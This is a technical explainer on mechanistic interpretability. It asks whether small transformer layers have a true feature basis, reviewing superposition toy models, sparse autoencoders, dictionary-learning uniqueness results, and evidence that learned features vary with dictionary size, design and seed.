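# Do small transformer layers have a true feature basis? What changing the architecture shows

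## Layers, features and what a "true" basis would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, based on examining the numbers inside it. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer turns text into long lists of numbers. To interpret these lists, a researcher has to choose units to describe them in, either single numbers or particular combinations of numbers. The chosen set of units is called a feature basis. Researchers disagree about whether a transformer layer has one correct feature basis, which good tools would find, or whether the units they report come from the tools and the network's design. One way to test this is to change the layer and see which structure remains.

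### What a layer computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector of $d$ numbers called the residual stream, with $d$ in the hundreds for a small model and in the tens of thousands for a large one. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Each of its $d$ entries is called a residual channel.

A standard layer adds to the stream twice. If $h$ stands for the stream as it enters the layer, then, in the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of the field,

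$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The attention part runs first, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on the updated stream. Both parts only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the original token vectors plus everything earlier parts have added.

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with four learned matrices. Three of them produce a query, a key and a value vector at every position: $Q = W_Q h$, $K = W_K h$ and $V = W_V h$. The head compares queries with keys to get a table of weights,

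$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and the softmax makes each row of the table positive and sum to one. A row fixes how much a position takes from each position it can attend to. The head then adds $W_O V A^\top$ to the stream. Programmers usually write the heads as one joint operation, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that running each head alone and summing the results gives exactly the same output. A researcher can therefore delete one head and leave the others in place.

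The MLP treats each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2.$$

$W_1$ maps the stream to a vector that is typically four times as long. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. In the original transformer it was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one entry of $\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1)$. Its row in $W_1$ determines which inputs make it fire, and when it fires, it adds its column in $W_2$ to the stream.

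These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a step that rescales the stream each time a part reads it. Elhage and colleagues showed that all of this step can be folded into the neighbouring matrices except the rescaling by a single number, which varies with the input.

### One vector in two sets of axes

A network's activations are the values it computes on a given input, and the numbers in an activation vector depend on the axes used to write it. For example, a residual stream with two channels might hold the vector $(3, 4)$. If we replace the original axes with new ones along the perpendicular unit vectors $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (0.8, -0.6)$, the same vector becomes $(5, 0)$, even though the network has not changed.

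Suppose also that the network adds a multiple of $u$ when the text is French and a multiple of $v$ when the text is computer code. In the new axes, a French input might have coordinates $(5, 0)$ and a code input $(0, 5)$. In the channel axes, the same inputs have coordinates $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$, so the first channel is high for both. Each channel responds to both French and code, whereas each new axis responds to only one of them.

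"French" and "code" are features in this example. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Researchers often take it to be a direction in the activations, but usage varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word may refer to: a neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a component of a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a feature as having a causal influence on the model's behaviour, while the looser usage does not require the network to use the direction.

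### Features, neurons and dictionaries

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) begins by remarking that it would be very convenient if each neuron fired for a single feature. Often a neuron is instead polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In the small language model that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

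The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the French and code example, the two features are at right angles in two dimensions, and the first channel still mixes them. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also distinguishes features that interfere with one another from features that are only misaligned with the neurons.

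To look for features that do not line up with neurons, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. The SAE approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it fires, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises two things, the squared error of the reconstruction and the sum of the $f_i$, and the second penalty is what keeps most latents at zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, training on 8 billion activation vectors. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072. So the feature basis of a layer may hold far more directions than the layer has neurons, and the researcher sets the number.

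A circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The best-known example continues a repeated sequence. If the text has contained "A B" and now reads "A" again, a head in an earlier layer has already recorded at the position of "B" that "A" came before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that record to find "B" and raise its probability. Researchers can test such a claim by ablation, which means removing a part, or fixing its output at zero or at its mean, and seeing what changes.

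The transformers and SAEs all start training from a random set of numbers, called the seed, and two seeds give two independently trained models. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds often share fewer than half of their features, and that frequent and semantically clear features are the most stable.

### Changing the layer on purpose

An architectural perturbation is a deliberate change to a layer's design, training signal or parts, made to see which internal structure survives or appears. Some researchers alter the design and train a new model from scratch. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues trained transformers with no MLPs and at most two attention layers. Bricken and colleagues describe attempts to force neurons to fire rarely. The extreme case, which allowed only one active neuron at a time, removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.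 Training a new model shows what the altered layer learns, but does not by itself show whether the ordinary layer had learned the same thing.

Other researchers leave training alone and edit the trained network, for example by ablation or activation patching. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes activation patching as a procedure in which researchers run the model on an input where the behaviour occurs, then on a similar input where it does not. They copy one internal state from the first run into the second and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Such edits act directly on the model under study, but they can push its activations into a state that no real input would produce.

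Experiments can also keep the layer's formulas and change how the weights are trained, through either the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) or the training signal. In practice, individual residual channels have special significance, although the mathematics of the transformer implies that they should not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and provisionally attributed this to Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales its updates separately for each dimension. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* follows up by comparing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent.

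Most of these experiments use small models, partly because they take less compute to train. Each design change requires a new model, and a careful study trains several seeds of each version. Small models are also simpler to follow from end to end. In a one-layer transformer, no later layer intervenes, so a neuron's effect on the predicted next token is a matrix product if layer normalisation is set aside. Toy models are smaller still, and the researcher invents their features and so knows the right answer beforehand. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) likens the toy model of superposition to a model organism in biology. Findings from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did see induction heads in large models too, but they made little headway with MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's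 parameters.

A perturbation needs a matched control, meaning a model that differs only in the change under test or one that has the same loss (the prediction error that training reduces). Suppose a layer with rarely active neurons has tidier neurons than a standard layer, but the altered model also predicts text less well. The neurons may be tidier only because the model learned less, and comparing it with a standard model trained to the same loss would help test this. The comparison also needs several seeds. Barez and colleagues argue that when two SAE designs differ by less than two seeds of the same design do, nobody can confidently attribute the difference to the design. The same reasoning applies to changes in the transformer.

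### Three senses of "true"

When researchers ask whether a feature basis is the true one, they may be asking any of three things.

A "true" basis may mean one that the layer's own construction favours. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes matter to the computation in a way that other axes do not. Axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions form a privileged basis. According to Elhage and colleagues (2021), a transformer's MLP neurons and attention patterns have a privileged basis by design, while its residual stream, queries, keys and values do not. Privileged axes need not be meaningful, however. Elhage and colleagues expected the activation function to push features onto the neuron axes, but they found most neurons hard to interpret. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model and often responded to clusters of short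 phrases with similar meanings.

They may mean that the basis can be uniquely recovered. Suppose some fixed dictionary $D^*$ generates the activations, so that $h = D^* z^* + \epsilon$, where $z^*$ has few non-zero entries and $\epsilon$ is noise. The dictionary is identifiable if the evidence determines it uniquely, apart from relabelling and rescaling. Zhao explains that sparsity matters because rotated axes reconstruct the activations just as well when every direction is active on every input. If inputs tend to activate one direction at a time, most rotations spoil the sparsity, so the data determine one set of axes. Even then, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

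Or they may mean that the network causally uses the basis, so changing one of its units changes the output in the way the unit's label predicts. Barez and colleagues break this into necessity (removing the feature removes the behaviour), sufficiency (activating it alone produces the behaviour) and specificity (the effect matches the label and nothing else). Finding a concept in the activations does not establish any of these, because a layer can contain information without the rest of the network using it.

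An invented example shows how much the senses of "true" can differ. An MLP has two ReLU neurons, and every input is either French or code. French of strength $s$ sets the neurons to $(2s, s)$, and code of strength $s$ sets them to $(s, 2s)$. Both neurons have the same column $w$ in $W_2$, so the layer adds $(n_1 + n_2)\,w$ to the stream, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the activations.

The construction favours the neuron axes, but each neuron fires for both French and code. A dictionary of two directions that rebuilds every activation with one active entry has only one solution, $(2, 1)$ for French and $(1, 2)$ for code, so this basis can be recovered uniquely even though the construction does not favour it. The rest of the network uses only the sum of the two neurons' activations, a direction that belongs to neither basis. French of strength 1 and code of strength 1 both give a sum of 3, so swapping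 one for the other leaves the output unchanged. Deleting the French latent on a French input does change the output, because the sum drops from 3 to 0, so this ablation could wrongly suggest that the rest of the network distinguishes French from code.

Real layers are harder to interpret than this one. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They didn't choose, but they thought that finding similar features in different models was evidence that models are composed of features. Researchers who do choose hold one of three views. Some think a layer has one true set of features, usually more numerous than its neurons, and that a good enough method will find it. Others think the features depend on the method, because many dictionaries describe the same activations about equally well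 and the researcher's choices determine which one gets reported. A third group thinks the real units are in the weights, so researchers should decompose the learned matrices rather than the activations they produce.

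## The view that a layer has one true set of features

Researchers who hold this view think that a trained layer builds its activations from a fixed list of features, and that the list doesn't depend on the tool used to find it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues gave the intuition behind this view. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures, even though all four are functions of the input. They found this intuition hard to turn into a definition, and conceded that the one they had in mind for the paper is slightly circular. It defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

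On this view, a small layer is a noisy, compressed copy of an imagined, much larger layer. The larger layer has one neuron for each feature, and most of its neurons are at zero on any given input. Finding the true features means recovering the larger layer's activations from the smaller layer's.

### The superposition toy model

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to see whether a trained network would compress features in this way. The input $x$ stands for the activations of the imagined larger layer. It has $n$ entries, and each entry is a feature because the experimenter has declared it to be one. An entry is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze $x$ into a vector $h$ with only $m$ entries, where $m < n$, and then rebuild it:

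$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in which the model stores feature $i$. Training minimises $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

The entries of $W^\top W$ are the overlaps $W_i \cdot W_j$. When feature $j$ is active, it changes the output for feature $i$ by that overlap times $x_j$. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. In a model without the ReLU, interference always adds to the loss, and the best the model can do is store the $m$ most important features at right angles and drop the rest. The ReLU turns negative outputs into zeros, so if only one feature is active, a negative overlap does no harm, and a negative bias $b$ can cancel a small positive one.

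In the simplest case, a model has two dimensions in which to represent five features of varying importance. When every feature was always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as a pentagon.

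To see why a pentagon is worth having, suppose the five features matter equally and their directions have length 1. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap by $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$. Features two places apart are at 144° and overlap by about $-0.81$. With the bias at zero, the total squared error over five inputs, each containing a single feature at strength 1, is as follows.

| Arrangement in two dimensions | Error without ReLU | Error with ReLU |
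|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three left out | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature left out | 5 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

The bias then makes the pentagon clearly the better arrangement. If each direction's squared length grows to 1.45 and the bias is $-0.45$, the active feature comes out at $1.45 - 0.45 = 1$ and its neighbours at $1.45 \times 0.31 - 0.45 = 0$, so the error on these five inputs disappears. But weaker activations come out too low, so a feature at strength 0.5 comes out at about 0.28.

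The pentagon fails when certain features occur together. If the features are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon and features 1 and 3 are both on, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so the model outputs some of feature 2 and none of 1 or 3. This matters less when features are sparser. Among inputs that contain any feature, 39% contain two or more at 80% sparsity, 20% at 90%, and 10% at 95%.

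Larger toy models showed similar patterns. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, features tended to form small regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedrons. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry was probably peculiar to the toy model. They were more confident about superposition itself, and several outside researchers replicated the basic results. One of these groups, at Redwood Research, found that superposition appears under quite different conditions with other activation functions.

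*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied the same model at much larger sizes, using 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow models, some features got a direction of normal length and the others got one of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the width grew, the share of features with a normal-length direction rose smoothly to 100%. The width needed to reach 100% grows roughly as $E \log(n/E)$, where $n$ is the total number of features and $E$ is the average number active. Since the features are statistically identical, the random start of training presumably decides which ones a narrow model keeps. Two training runs with different seeds can therefore end up with different features even when the true features are known.

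Elhage and colleagues also trained a toy model to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 hidden neurons, this time with a ReLU on the hidden layer. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. When they were sparse enough, the model handled more features than it had neurons, and many neurons became polysemantic. The ReLU favours the neuron axes in both cases, but the features line up with them only in the dense case.

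Elhage and colleagues say that in their toy model, sparse structure in superposition is "actually the 'ground truth' of a model" and more than a convenient description. They can claim this because they put the features in. Their loss also compares $x'$ with $x$ entry by entry, so the training signal picks out those features. A language model's loss measures only how well it predicts the next token. The toy model therefore shows that networks can store a given list of features in superposition, but it does not show whether a language model has such a list.

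### Why sparse data can determine a dictionary

If a layer has such a list, a researcher still has to recover it from the activations. Two branches of mathematics explain why this may be possible. Compressed sensing applies when the directions are known and only the strengths of the features are unknown. A vector with $n$ entries, of which at most $k$ are non-zero, can be recovered after compression into roughly $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions, only slightly more than $k$. Guo and colleagues point out that their critical width follows the same formula. Dictionary learning applies to the harder case where the directions are unknown too.

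Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparse data can determine both the feature directions and their coefficients. Suppose activations come from $y = Aa$, where the columns of $A$ are the true directions and each $a$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. Suppose another dictionary $B$, with the same number of columns, also reproduces every $y$ using at most $k$ of its columns. If there is enough varied data and $A$ satisfies one condition, then $B$ has the same columns as $A$, apart from their order and scale.

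When only one feature is active at a time, every activation in the pentagon lies on one of five lines through the origin. The rival dictionary also uses one entry per activation, so it needs an entry on each line. It has only five entries, so each line gets exactly one. When there are more dimensions and two features can be active at once, each pair of features fills a plane instead. With enough examples from every pair, the rival dictionary has to reproduce the same planes. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 in a line along the direction of feature 1.

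The condition on $A$ is that any two different sets of strengths, each with at most $k$ active features, must produce different activations. The pentagon meets this condition for $k = 1$ but fails it for $k = 2$, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same vector as feature 2 at strength 0.62. No method that uses only the activations could tell these two inputs apart.

In one version of the theorem, $k+1$ random examples for every possible combination of $k$ features are enough data. For 4,096 features with three active at a time, that comes to about 46 billion examples. Far fewer may be enough, but text is also unlikely to contain every combination. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes the condition that the data cover every combination. It is enough to cover a regular collection of combinations in which,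 for each feature, the combinations that contain it have no other feature in common. Two features that always occur together violate this condition.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allowed for noise and for a dictionary of the wrong size. Small errors in the data lead to proportionally small errors in the recovered directions. A dictionary with too few entries cannot reproduce the data closely. One with too many may still contain most of the true directions, but the guarantee weakens quickly as entries are added. For example, suppose 100 features are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, and the data contain enough examples of the features in each row and each column occurring together. If the other conditions hold, a dictionary with 110 entries must contain at least 90 of the true directions, but at 200 entries the theorem no longer guarantees any.

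These theorems apply only if a fixed dictionary and sparse strengths generated the activations. Researchers can in principle check the conditions for a proposed solution, but Garfinkle and Hillar know of no efficient way to do so in general. Even if a unique solution exists, an SAE may not find it. An SAE penalises the sum of the feature strengths rather than the number of active features. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) treats recovery by this kind of penalty as a separate problem, and describes the assumption that every training sample is perfectly sparse as unrealistic.

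### The one-layer transformer

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made this group's first detailed attempt to apply the idea to a language model, a one-layer transformer. They trained two copies of the transformer with different seeds on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained dictionaries of many sizes on each. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. They chose SAEs partly because a more powerful algorithm might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot read, whereas an SAE does about as much computation as an MLP layer.

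To test whether latents are easier to interpret than neurons, one of the paper's authors rated both without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable". The sample was small, with 162 latents and neurons in total. A larger automated test found a smaller gap. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, then used it to predict which tokens the unit makes more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

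Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fires. That share rises to 98% when the latent fires strongly and falls to 25% at its weakest activations. The latent doesn't correspond to any single neuron. Its direction draws on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron that matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

Bricken and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these latents. Subtracting the Arabic latent from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. When they held it at a high value in the middle of a list of numbers, the model's generated text changed to fit the latent's label. These results are stronger evidence than the ratings, because the SAE was not trained on the model's outputs. If its latents were only patterns in the text, we would have little reason to expect their effects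 on the output to match their labels.

The latents also recurred across seeds. For each latent from the first transformer, Bricken and colleagues found the latent from the second whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The Arabic latent and its match had a correlation of 0.91. But latents with similar activations did not always have similar effects on the output. Two latents that responded to the same journal abbreviation had activations correlated at 0.98, yet their direct effects on the possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and the rest of their effects looked like interference from other features that share the same neurons.

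Unwanted effects of this kind are still a problem for the view's supporters. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to understanding its circuits in general.

To test whether the latents simply reflected the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained transformer and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new latents fired on a single token. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides. They based this on inspecting the latents, but other researchers have since made the comparison using scores and in larger models.

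The dictionary did not capture everything in the layer. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides. With the largest dictionary, which had 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. They advised caution about these figures, because each further gain probably requires many more features than the last.

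### Feature splitting

The dictionaries of different sizes contained different latents. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. The one with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

The three base64 latents split in a way the authors had not expected. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The digit latent did less to promote another digit as the next token, which makes sense because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third puzzled the authors until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Similarly, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose promoted words such as "denominator", while a finer one for machine learning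 promoted "dataset" and "classifier". In these cases, the finer latents correspond to differences in what the network predicts.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary were large enough. Many of these "true features" would have similar directions and so form tight clusters. A small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broad latent, and a larger one would separate its members. If this is right, researchers need not worry much about dictionary size, because a small dictionary summarises a large one. It would also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds, since they may divide the same cluster differently.

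The conjecture implies that splitting should stop once the dictionary is large enough. If latents kept splitting into finer distinctions that made no difference to the network's output, it would be hard to argue that the extra latents were true features. Latents also sometimes merged as the dictionary grew, so the small dictionaries do not simply group the latents of the large ones.

### What the view assumes

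In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assume, as the uniqueness theorems do, that each activation vector is a sparse sum of fixed directions. They call these directions "ground truth network features" and aim for a dictionary with a close match for each. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their latents scored higher on an automated interpretability test than the residual channels or the directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. They suggested that SAEs may work less well there, or that the test may miss features whose meaning lies mostly in their effect on the output.

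Writing activations as such a sum assumes that features are linear, meaning that each one has a fixed direction. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is the natural format for a network, because most of its operations are linear and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step. The assumption is hard to refute. Bricken and colleagues describe an apparent counterexample from earlier research that disappeared when a second group looked for different features. This supports linearity, but as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The one-layer transformer is also an unusually favourable case for linearity, because its MLP activations affect the output almost linearly.

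Features must also be additive, so that two of them together produce the sum of what each produces alone. An MLP neuron can break this rule. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$, where $p$ is 1 if the token is "the" and $q$ is 1 if the text is mathematical. It outputs 0 when only one of these conditions holds and 1 when both do. A dictionary can restore additivity by treating "the" in mathematical text as a separate feature. Bricken and colleagues found many latents of this type.

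The uniqueness theorems depend mainly on the assumption that features are sparse. An SAE is a poor test of that assumption, because its training penalty makes latents sparse whether or not the network's features are. Bricken and colleagues made a more modest argument for sparsity, that the few features researchers do understand in language models tend to be rare.

Lastly, each feature must be one-dimensional, with a single number for its strength. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries contained over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. These may be separate features or, as Bricken and colleagues mention, parts of one two-dimensional family, with the token along one dimension and the context along the other. If the context varies continuously, the number of latents would depend on how finely the dictionary divides it.

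## The view that the features depend on the method

The view that features depend on the method has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that today's methods fail to find a single definite set of features, and the stronger is that no such set exists. Most of the experiments directly support only the weaker version.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a definite, or canonical, set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic. A complete set leaves no feature out, and an atomic one contains no unit that breaks down into smaller units. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary would reach the true features. Leask and colleagues tested this by comparing dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same activations.

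### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so a researcher can add a latent's term from one SAE to another SAE's sum and see whether the reconstruction error goes up or down. They call this SAE stitching.

The error falls if the small dictionary has nothing like the added latent, because the latent supplies missing information. Leask and colleagues call this a "novel" latent. The error rises if the small dictionary already has a near copy, because the sum then counts the same information twice. They call this a "reconstruction latent".

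Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, the overlap between two directions once both have length 1. It equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, because latents below that level tended to reduce the error.

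The dictionary with 1,536 latents contained 657 that had no close match among the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary. Adding these 657 to the smallest dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%. One unmatched latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error was 3.29 when this latent was active and 2.70 on other text. The larger dictionary's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

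For latents that did have close matches, Leask and colleagues linked every pair with a similarity above 0.7, then swapped each linked group in the small dictionary for its counterparts from the large one. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they moved in steps from 768 latents to 12,288, and both operations reduced the error on average. They could do the same with two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, using a threshold of 0.4.

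So the small dictionaries miss some information altogether, whereas Bricken and colleagues had suggested that a small dictionary summarises a large one. Someone who believes in a true set of features can accept that small dictionaries are incomplete and train a larger one. It would be stronger evidence against that belief if large dictionaries had faults of their own.

### Taking large dictionaries apart

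Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imagined network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents and describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary might have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the same input with a single "blue square" latent.

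The training penalty is lower for the combined latent. Suppose "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each is active at strength 1. The two separate latents have a total strength of 2, but a single latent pointing halfway between them produces the same vector at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the dictionary has room, training will therefore tend to combine features that the network may represent separately.

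To find out whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE learned 2,304 "meta-latents" and approximated each direction with about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. One for rugby broke down into sports, Ireland and words beginning with R.

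The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of its closest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. In another test, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

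The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions would explain about 5% of another random direction, although a trained dictionary would do somewhat better than a random one. The latents clearly share components, but almost half of the variance is unexplained, and some of it may be specific to Einstein or to rugby.

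Decomposing a direction into parts also doesn't show that the network uses those parts. The Einstein direction could be close to a sum of other directions while a later layer still reads it as a single unit.

### A direction that is also a sum of directions

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that a network may use both a feature and the parts that make it up, and that no dictionary can then represent all of the network's features. He imagines a language model with 1,000 animal features in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activations. The 50 dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness, so the elephant direction is a mixture of attributes.

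Some circuits in this model read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for instance to work out that a furry animal may bother people with allergies. If $c_i$ is the strength of animal $i$, with direction $f_i$, and $c'_j$ is the strength of attribute $j$, with direction $g_j$, then the activation vector is

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j g_j.$$

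Each sum already equals the whole vector. A dictionary that contained all 1,050 features at their proper strengths would produce $2a$.

For example, let size be $(1, 0)$, furriness $(0, 1)$ and elephant $(0.8, -0.6)$, meaning large and not furry. On an elephant input the activations are $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the circuits read a size of 0.8, a furriness of $-0.6$ and an elephant strength of 1. All three readings are correct, but adding up the features at these strengths gives $(1.6, -1.2)$, twice the actual activations. Halving every strength corrects the sum, but then only half of the elephant circuit's reading comes from the elephant feature, and the rest comes from size and furriness.

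Using only one of the two lists doesn't solve the problem. A circuit that reads size has small connections to a thousand animals in an animal dictionary, while a circuit that stores a fact about elephants has connections to up to fifty attributes in an attribute dictionary. The example keeps two of the assumptions behind the search for true features, that each feature has a fixed direction and that it has a single strength. It breaks only the assumption that the activations are the sum of all the features. Bushnaq guesses that real networks also break the single-strength assumption.

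One objection is that the attributes are the real units, and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them. This model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq replies that some circuits would still specifically read the elephant direction, and that describing those circuits in terms of attributes would make them as hard to follow as describing them in terms of neurons. He also expects the problem to remain if each animal has some random directions of its own in addition to its attributes.

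The example is invented, and no one yet knows how often trained networks resemble it. It only partly supports the stronger version of the view. The imagined model has no correct dictionary, but it does have 1,050 definite features, which a researcher could find by looking at what each circuit reads.

### The same dictionary size with another seed

Dictionaries of different sizes could disagree just because one has more latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ruled out this explanation by changing only the seed. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

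The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched latents between dictionaries using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the reconstruction. They ran the matching once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

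Only 42% of the latents were shared. Among nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared 30% of them.

The shared latents tended to be the ones that fired often and were easy to describe, but many unmatched latents were interpretable too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test of whether the description predicted where the latent fired. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so someone who trained only that SAE would probably have missed it.

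Leask and colleagues got a very different result for GPT-2. When they compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. They looked only at decoder directions and let several latents share one counterpart. The sharing probably matters little, because Paulo and Belrose found almost the same overlap with and without it.

The SAE's design seems to matter more. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input and set the rest to zero. Leask and colleagues used the older design, with a ReLU and a penalty on the latents' total strength. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs of the older design agreed more across seeds, even at the same sparsity. They also found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. So a figure such as 42% or 94% reflects the SAE's design,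 size and training length as well as the layer, and is only weak evidence about the layer alone.

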